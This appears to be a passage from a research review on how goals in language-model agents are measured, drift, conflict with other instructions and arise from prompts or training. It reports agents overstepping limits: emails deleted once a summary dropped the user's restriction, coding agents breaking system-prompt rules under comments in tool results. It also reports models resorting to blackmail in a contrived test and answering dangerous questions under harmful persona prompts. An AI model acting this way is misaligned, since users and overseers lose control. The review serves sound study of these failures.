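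The team also rotated and reflected the grids, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly changed the results, and the team concludes that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But an unchanged average doesn't rule out a directional bias. If the original grids were random, a model with a habit of moving right would gain from reflection about as often as it lost, and its average score would stay the same. It would be more informative to check whether each grid's score changed more after reflection than between two runs on the same grid.

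In a further test, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked its way. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. However, only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, and perhaps half of those would go towards the key by chance, since most steps on a grid lead either towards or away from any given square.

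In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it took the same route when there was no key, so a preference for that side of the grid could explain some of this result.

They suggest that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in video games, and that this association competes with the prompted goal. The prompt may also be a cause, because it explains keys and doors at length, even for grids without a door, and includes an instruction, labelled "Important", that "you must pick up the key before you can open the door". GPT-4o's ants made a similar mistake when they followed the nest's scent without carrying food, until the word "only" in the prompt ruled this out. Removing the passage about keys from the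 prompt would help separate these explanations.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The block score and the grid test both start from a goal that the experimenter already knows. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that can also search for an unknown one. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing:

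score = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

The main example is a mouse that has to go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese doesn't specify how competent it is, so the method uses the level of competence that best predicts its behaviour, which here gives the cheese side a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

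This score depends on both the mouse's ability and how strongly it pursues the goal. If the mouse goes the wrong way 20% of the time because it has a cold and can't smell well, it scores 0.19 however much it wants the cheese. If someone had tested its sense of smell separately, Everitt and colleagues' formula would give it (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1.

The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to score a language model on the text it produces. A harness helps because it gives the text consequences that we can score, such as the amount of food in a simulated nest. But the calculation may be impractical for large problems, and it requires running many alternative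 behaviours in the same environment.

The team tested the measure on a small grid with a target square and a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for reaching the target fell even though it still behaved optimally, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. However, when the program searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's route, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the best-predicting goal was to reach those squares alone, which was narrower than the goal the researchers had set.

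### When several goals fit the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable, because any goal that fits the behavior observed so far can have a slightly more specific version that also fits. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win within an hour.

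Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which behaviour gives no evidence about goals. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that doesn't may wander in the same way. If the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues give a system a score of zero for any goal it cannot affect, but zero is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They accept that a lack of evidence is not evidence of absence. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with some of these cases.

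Groups of agents cause a more practical problem. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This affects most simulations that replace ants or birds with language models, because they involve many agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a researcher's model of it, not an objective property of the system. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. But to judge whether an agent persists, the researcher still has to decide what goal it would be pursuing.

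The ambiguity is easier to handle when the goal comes from a prompt, because the prompt supplies the leading candidate. The experimenter then needs situations in which this candidate and its rivals lead to different actions. The useless key is one such situation, since an agent pursuing only the shortest route will not detour to collect it. "Bring food to the nest" and "follow the nest's scent when carrying food" normally produce the same moves from an ant, but an experimenter could separate them by making the scent lead away from the nest and including this in the observation. A finite set of tests cannot rule out every rival, but it can rule out the ones that matter for a particular use.

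### Two doctors who agree until the patients change

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this even when the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise, the system always chooses the action it expects to work best, and its expectations match what really happens in the conditions where the observer has watched it. In other conditions, those expectations can be wrong or unknown to the observer, because they depend on the system's world model, its internal picture of how causes lead to effects.

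In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The observer wants to know which one the system will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The example's equations give the following recovery rates under two possible world models.

| | Ordinary patients, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
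|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment Y | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system gives ordinary patients treatment Y whether it has model A or model B, so its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. For the new patients, it continues to give Y if it has model A but switches to X if it has model B.

The past behaviour is still useful because it narrows what the system could expect for the new patients. The advantage it expects from Y could lie anywhere between −100 and +100 percentage points, and the observations narrow this to between −40 and +80. Watching the system under several different conditions can narrow the range further, sometimes enough to rule out an action. But if the observer knows only that something will change and not how, the observations rule out nothing.

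The range becomes wider if the system has learned a substitute goal in training, such as improving a measurement that usually goes with health. If the substitute indicates health at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the guaranteed range in this example is −64 to +82. If nobody knows how the two are related, the range is again −100 to +100.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve goals many steps away, even unreliably, must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. Testing an agent on long and varied tasks should therefore leave fewer competing explanations of its behavior. The proof gives no useful guarantee for agents that only look one step ahead, and a simulated ant controlled by a prompted language model without memory may be one of them.

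### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour fits several explanations, its internal workings might help researchers choose between them. Researchers can record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can then train a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from them, such as where the goal is.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can find goals. Two systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes, and a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. As a demonstration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This shows that goals can be hard to compare across networks, but a probe of one model's activations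 doesn't have to work for any other model.

Arghal and colleagues built such a probe for GPT-OSS-20B. The probe took the model's activations from just before it began to reason, along with a square's coordinates, and predicted what the square contained. It was right for about 70 to 75% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was much less accurate about walls.

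The team then checked the model's mistakes against these decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. The team takes this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to separate the two, but the figure probably overstates the case. A decoded map contains the probe's errors as well as any the model makes. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%). Often two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. Testing the moves against randomly distorted maps would show how many.

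Another probe predicted the model's future moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time from activations before, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted five moves in a row correctly at most 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often contain several identical moves in a row.

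A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, the team ran the model on two versions of a grid, with the agent or the goal in different places, and copied activations from one run into the other. If those activations determine the move, the move should change. Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying those of all layers did, but that replaces everything the network has computed about the grid, which is almost the same as giving it the other grid as input. The experiment therefore doesn't identify which internal representation guides the move.

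*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) continued this work with the same model and some of the same researchers. It distinguishes three reasons for a bad move: the model has a wrong picture of the grid, it prefers the wrong outcome, or it fails to act on what it has right. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still walked into it. A test of the move alone would have missed this difference between the model's report and its action.

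They also tried to measure the third kind of failure by estimating, over 3,194 decisions, how much value each chosen move lost compared with the best move, given the beliefs the probe decoded from the model. The loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the decoded beliefs had become less precise. But the values come from a model of GPT-OSS-20B's preferences that predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, so these figures deserve less weight than the results of the team's direct intervention experiments.

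In those experiments, the team added a sentence to the model's written reasoning stating that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if it had been less than 70% confident in its eventual action, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the choice 9.6% of the time. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

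Experimenters can control this model's next move much better through its written reasoning than through the activation edits they have tried. The reasoning is less reliable as a record of when the model makes its choice. When the team interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an answer, the model's preferred move had typically stopped changing about halfway through. Where the text later stated a decision, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

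## Does a prompted goal last through long runs and conflicting instructions?

In Jimenez-Romero's ant simulation, every call to GPT-4o contained the role prompt and no history, so the ants' task could not get lost as the run went on. Most agents now run in a harness that keeps adding observations, tool results and the model's own replies to the input, so the prompt that set the goal may end up as one paragraph followed by a hundred thousand tokens of other text.

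Suppose an ant with this kind of memory has the goal of bringing food to the nest. Over several hundred steps, it might spend more and more time exploring, which would be goal drift. It might drop the food at once because a message tells it to guard the entrance, which would mean another instruction had overridden the goal. Or it might forage well in seven runs out of ten and wander off in the other three, even with the same prompt and map. These failures need separate tests because an agent that avoids one may still show another.

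### A fund manager who gets a lot of email

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for drift with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt made the model a portfolio manager with one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each company's shares suited only one goal. At every step, which stood for a quarter of a year, the model read an update and traded shares. Over 30 steps it also received news and emails in favour of the other goal, but no message directly told it to switch.

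The drift score compares two runs. If the model invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when nobody pressures it, and 60% when people do, the score is 0.2.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. But drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the model should ignore emissions. Much of the drift therefore probably came from how the models interpreted the goal. A manager whose clients write every quarter about pollution might reasonably conclude that they don't want profit regardless of the pollution it causes.

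In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling their old shares than at choosing new ones, although the prompt told them to do both.

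### Newer models, and other models' mistakes

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a strongly worded prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. This is an improvement, but GPT-4o mini is a weak baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already done well with a strong prompt.

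Their score depends on what the agent holds at a given moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

An agent scores 0.2 if it has 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones, and 0.5 if it keeps everything in cash.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps, then another model continued for 10 more with GPT-4o mini's whole history in its input. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Models that reasoned at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. When GPT-4o mini's history included 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

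Part of this comes from models not selling the wrong shares. The new model also inherits those shares, so it starts with a high score even if all its own purchases are right. In the version with the temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly and kept the old shares. But inherited shares can't explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the portfolio worse after taking over in the simpler version.

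The team also built a hospital simulation, in which the agent has to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff messages and deaths push it to treat the sickest first. The score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four possible mistakes, so a queue that runs uninsured, insured, insured, uninsured has two and scores 0.5. Most models recovered well from GPT-4o mini's history, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning was less steady than it had been under ordinary pressure at the fund. These results suggest that drift depends a good deal on the task, though there were only five runs per condition.

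The longest runs with current models are more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026), agents built three-dimensional computer games from scratch, using around a thousand model calls per game. A language model then judged whether a sample of actions from each part of the run still served the task. It judged that 100% of the sampled actions did for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's lapses on the largest games came mostly in the first quarter of the run, whereas we would expect them to come later if the goal faded with time. In many of these lapses, the agent started writing code when it should only have been planning.

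That experiment tested endurance but not resistance to pressure, because nobody in it argued for building a different game. Staying on task also didn't guarantee quality, since people who played the games much preferred those of the two GPT models to Kimi K3's. Agents sometimes have good reasons to leave a plan. GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter of large builds, mostly because of additions approved along the way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

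### When another message contradicts the prompt

Developers usually want a model to rank instructions by source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool results. Tests of this ranking put two sources in conflict. In an example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for at least three. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) varies how forceful each instruction is and also counts how often the model tries to satisfy both.

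Menon and colleagues ran a test of this kind at the simulated fund. The system prompt set profit as the goal, and the user's first message asked for low emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, although both had withstood 30 steps of emails. Qwen3-235B came third in this test but was among the worst at recovering from another agent's drift. Obeying the official ranking of instructions and resisting gradual pressure are evidently separate abilities, so researchers can't infer one from a test of the other.

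Developers can train models to respect the ranking of instructions. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites half of the user prompts in a training set to contradict the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model being trained for following the higher-ranked prompt. But most tests of this ability use short exchanges written in advance. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that even IHEval, a broad earlier test, supplies ready-made tool results instead of letting the model use tools.

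Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested agents that did use tools. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 programming requests under a rule in the system prompt. One rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments against the rule, ranging from friendly tips to warnings about legal trouble. The model receives these comments as tool results, so they should have the lowest rank.

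GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to skip the check, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. It drifted little when the rule was to perform the check and the comments contained arguments for speed. Similarly, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were willing to break a rule that required them to export personal data, but not one that protected it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, giving up privacy when the comments contained requests for more useful data.

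Refusals did not count as violations, so in these cases the agents did the work and disregarded the rule. Many people would want an agent to object to a rule like this instead. The rise over time is harder to interpret, because the agents kept meeting new arguments as the run went on. When there were no comments, violations clearly rose only for a rule about writing passwords into the code, and the team suspects those violations were mistakes.

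### Staying in character

In a simulation, the goal often comes with a role, which the model can also lose. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that copies of LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, drifted significantly from their assigned character within eight rounds of talking to each other.

*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to measure drift from a prompted role without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, the harness makes a separate call with the same system prompt and history and asks fixed questions about the role. For an ant, a question might be "What do you do when you find food?" The harness turns the answers into embeddings and measures their distance from those of the initial answers. This detects changes in how the model describes its role, but an agent can describe an ant's duties correctly and still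 not pick up the food. The distance can also miss important changes because some encoders, including the first one Le and colleagues used, barely distinguish opposite statements.

The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from those of their usual assistant character. They moved most in conversations about philosophy or therapy, and hardly at all in those about programming. These findings concern the character that developers train into a model, not one assigned by a prompt, but they suggest that the number of turns alone is a poor predictor of drift.

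Fine-tuning may make an assigned role more stable. In *Point of Order* (2025), models played the speakers at long civic meetings, and the researchers measured how recognisable each speaker was early and late in the meeting. Recognisability changed by 0.128 on average when only a prompt defined the speaker, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped in 12 of 18 comparisons. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 18 tosses about 12% of the time, so the evidence is modest.

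### The same prompt, different failures

An agent can also fail differently each time it runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models that fail will consistently pursue a wrong goal or will act in ways that serve no goal at all. To find out, they split a model's error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a varying part, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

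Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

The split of error into bias² and variance is easiest to follow with the Brier score, one of the measures used. For a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, we write the correct answer as a list with 1 for A and 0 for every other option, and do the same for the model's answer in each run. The error is the average squared distance between the model's lists and the correct list. The bias² is the squared distance between the correct list and the average of the model's lists, and the variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual lists and their average.

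| The model's answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The model in the third row is the best of the four but has the highest error incoherence, which is possible because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. The model in the last row guesses at random, so it picks no wrong answer more often than the others, yet half of its error counts as bias.

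The team gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

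This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. If one answer to a question has a short justification and several others each need a long argument, long attempts will vary more, whichever model makes them. Setting a larger reasoning budget also slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which is hard to explain if length itself causes inconsistency.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to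 reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future accidents may look more like an AI that intends to run a power plant but gets distracted by French poetry than like the pursuit of a hidden aim. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 on the paper's measure of incoherence and still pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability, as it does in the small imitating models, and that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

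In a comment on that post, a member of the paper's team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that parts of the text overstated what the results mean for AI safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, defended the rest. The measure does allow for a model that secretly pursues its own aim, because such a model would make consistent errors. On size, Sohl-Dickstein says that greater intelligence went with less consistent errors in two of three settings. But one of those is a survey of people's impressions and the other is the experiment with small imitating models, so RobertM is more convincing here. The finding about length is much stronger, and RobertM does not dispute it.

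The measure is also limited for prompted goals because it compares the outcomes of separate runs and does not follow a goal within a single run. GPT-5 mini's programming agents had all broken the same rule by the ninth request, so their drift by then was both large and perfectly consistent.

### Why a goal gives way

One possible explanation is that the prompt makes up less and less of the input. A 500-token prompt is half of a 1,000-token input but 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. Language models use attention, which gives each earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the prompt's weight falls as the conversation grows. The weight need not fall in proportion to the prompt's share of the input, because a model can learn to give important tokens much more weight than others.

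Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the prompt causes drift by replacing the steps on the temporary goal with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than with the real history. Meaningless filler is probably easier to ignore than real conversation, but distance doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift.

The evidence for imitation is better. After 30 purchases of oil shares, the most natural continuation for a model trained to predict text is another purchase. When Arike and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They call this only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The takeovers from GPT-4o mini are stronger evidence, because models drifted after taking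 over its history but hardly drifted when they had produced the history themselves.

Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps show whether models ignore a prompt because they imitate their own earlier actions or because the prompt is too far back. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Both had followed the profit prompt for 30 steps when their history agreed with it, so distance alone can't explain the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The failures also cast doubt on some apparent successes, because a model that stays on course for 30 steps may be copying its own early actions as much as following its instructions.

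Preferences that a model acquired in training can also conflict with the prompt. The lopsided results on security and privacy are the clearest evidence. Arike and colleagues likewise found that emails worked better when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm than when they bluntly demanded a change. An ant's goal of gathering food probably doesn't conflict with any strong preference from training, but a simulated parasite's goal might. This is a guess, because Saebo and colleagues tested only conflicts involving security or privacy.

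### Reminders, summaries and separate notes

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levels off instead of growing without limit, and that reminding the model of its goal lowers that level. In a hypothetical example, if each turn adds 0.1 to the drift and the model corrects a quarter of the existing drift, the total stops growing at 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. If reminders raise the corrected share to half, it stops at 0.2.

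Restarting with an empty history, as the ants did at every step, should also help if imitation is the main problem, but the agent loses its memory. As a compromise, harnesses for long tasks usually use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary written by a model.

Instructions can be lost when an agent's earlier context is replaced with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards, when a message told it to continue. The summary had dropped the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the restriction survived (8%). Repeating the restriction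 after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Across several kinds of conversation, the summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. Some test conversations were artificial. One set joined more than a hundred unrelated chats, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% even of the restrictions that people had really written in programming tasks.

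The game-building agents stayed on task through several compactions, probably because summaries are meant to preserve the main task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) adds that in real sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation. If the conversation in an ant simulation were summarised, the summary would probably keep "bring food to the nest" but might drop the rule to follow the nest's scent *only* when carrying food.

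Of the remedies Wang and colleagues tested, keeping such restrictions apart from the summary worked best. A separate program extracts them from the conversation and adds them as a list after each summary. This preserved over 90% of the restrictions, and models complied 93 to 96% of the time in multiple-choice tests. Summarising earlier also helped. In one type of conversation, summaries kept about 90% of restrictions at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000.

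## How does a goal set by a prompt differ from one produced by training?

In a test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a summary could remove the user's rule against deleting emails, because the rule was only a sentence in the agent's input. The agent's tendency to follow instructions came from the model's weights, which a summary could not change.

### Changing the text and changing the weights

A prompt changes the text that a model works from, while training changes its weights.

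Suppose again that the text ends with "the ant turns", and that "left" has a score of 2, "right" 1 and "back" 0, which gives "right" a probability of 24%. Adding "there is food on the right" to the prompt might raise the score of "right" to 4 and its probability to 87%. Deleting the added words returns the probability to 24%.

A developer could instead train the model on examples in which the ant turns right. Each training step raises the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If one step changes the scores by exactly these amounts, they become about 1.76 for "right", 1.33 for "left" and −0.09 for "back". The probability of "right" is then 55%, and it stays there without any mention of food in the prompt.

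Real training can't adjust one score in isolation, because it changes weights that the model uses for every text. Training on ants may therefore also change what the model writes about other subjects, such as bees or tax returns. A prompt affects only the replies that the model generates with that prompt in its input.

Reinforcement learning changes the same weights using scores that a grader (a program or another model) gives to the model's replies, so it doesn't need example answers.

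Models learn to follow prompted goals through training. A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word, just continues text. Given "You are an ant. Find food.", it might produce the next line of a children's story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts that researchers could already get useful answers from base models by starting the prompt with sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. One such prompt contained fourteen conversations. Developers now train models further so that they give helpful answers by default. Training determines how much a prompt can do, so the two are not rival sources of goals.

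### What next-word training leaves behind

Next-word training can also affect how well a model carries out a prompt that has nothing to do with predicting text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare this to human back pain, which is hard to explain without considering that our spines evolved for life on four legs. GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict Internet text, so they expected its errors to follow the statistics of that text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

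In tests, GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable, although the procedure is the same. It translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%.

They derive the effect of probable answers from Bayes' rule, which gives

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

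The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second is how common the answer is in general. Suppose the correct answer fits 20 times better than a near miss, but the near miss is 100 times more common in ordinary text. A system that follows this rule will favour the near miss by 5 to 1. The effect appears only where the model is somewhat unsure, because if the model could rule out the near miss entirely, the first factor for the near miss would be zero and its commonness wouldn't matter.

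A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model often did better than earlier ones, and it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

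Both models are now old, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others, not that any are impossible, so the figures don't show the limits of current models. The mechanism could still matter in simulations, where a role prompt may contain an unusual rule. For example, GPT-4o's first simulated birds often flew in the wrong direction, perhaps because mathematical writing measures angles differently from a compass.

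The evidence from McCoy and colleagues concerns the effects of a trained objective, although they call next-word prediction the system's goal. GPT-4 could make all these errors without aiming to produce probable text. Similarly, people may get back pain partly because their spines evolved from those of four-legged ancestors, even though they aren't trying to walk on four legs.

### A coin at the end of the level

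Training can also produce a goal that differs from the training objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward during training, so training didn't favour one over the other. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

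A trained model may also acquire traits that nobody chose. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied versions of Google's Gemini trained on example replies written by another model, the teacher. These versions sometimes confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher. Having a different teacher write the replies to some small sets of prompts removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out of the training data did not. A prompted goal is much easier to remove, because a developer can find the sentence that states it and delete it.

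In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong (2026) calls a toy project, a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and reinforcement learning used those ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompt order, but the trained models had different characters. One identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China, while another had learned to describe its answers as complete and worthy of full marks. The runs did not share a fixed objective, because there were two versions of the rating question and the ratings could change as the model changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small accidents early in training can grow than that one objective leads to many goals.

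### Removing, contradicting and relocating a goal

| What happens | A goal stated in the prompt | A disposition produced by training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the prompt | It disappears, unless the history still carries it | It stays, though it may need a cue to show |
| An instruction contradicts it | The result depends on how the model ranks the two instructions | It often resists, but some prompts override it |
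| The setting is unfamiliar | The model interprets the words and fills gaps from training | The model may pursue something that only coincided with the reward |

The history can matter a great deal, as it did when some of Menon and colleagues' models kept buying for profit after the goal in the system prompt had changed. Clearing the history along with the prompt should remove this effect, but would not change a trained habit.

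Trained dispositions can also depend on a prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of German replies. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. Training had stored the information in the weights, but the model acted on it only when the prompt named Pangolin.

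Training does not always override a conflicting prompt. GPT-5 mini's apparent preference for security did gradually weaken its compliance with an instruction to skip security checks. But *The Assistant Axis* tested prompts that assigned a harmful character to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of dangerous questions with such a prompt, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% without one. Newer models may resist these prompts better.

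### Characters, prompted and trained

Shanahan and colleagues set out the role-play account in 2023. It describes a language model as something like an actor, and the goals in its replies as belonging to the part it is playing. Marks and colleagues list this work as one of several forerunners of their own version, the persona selection model.

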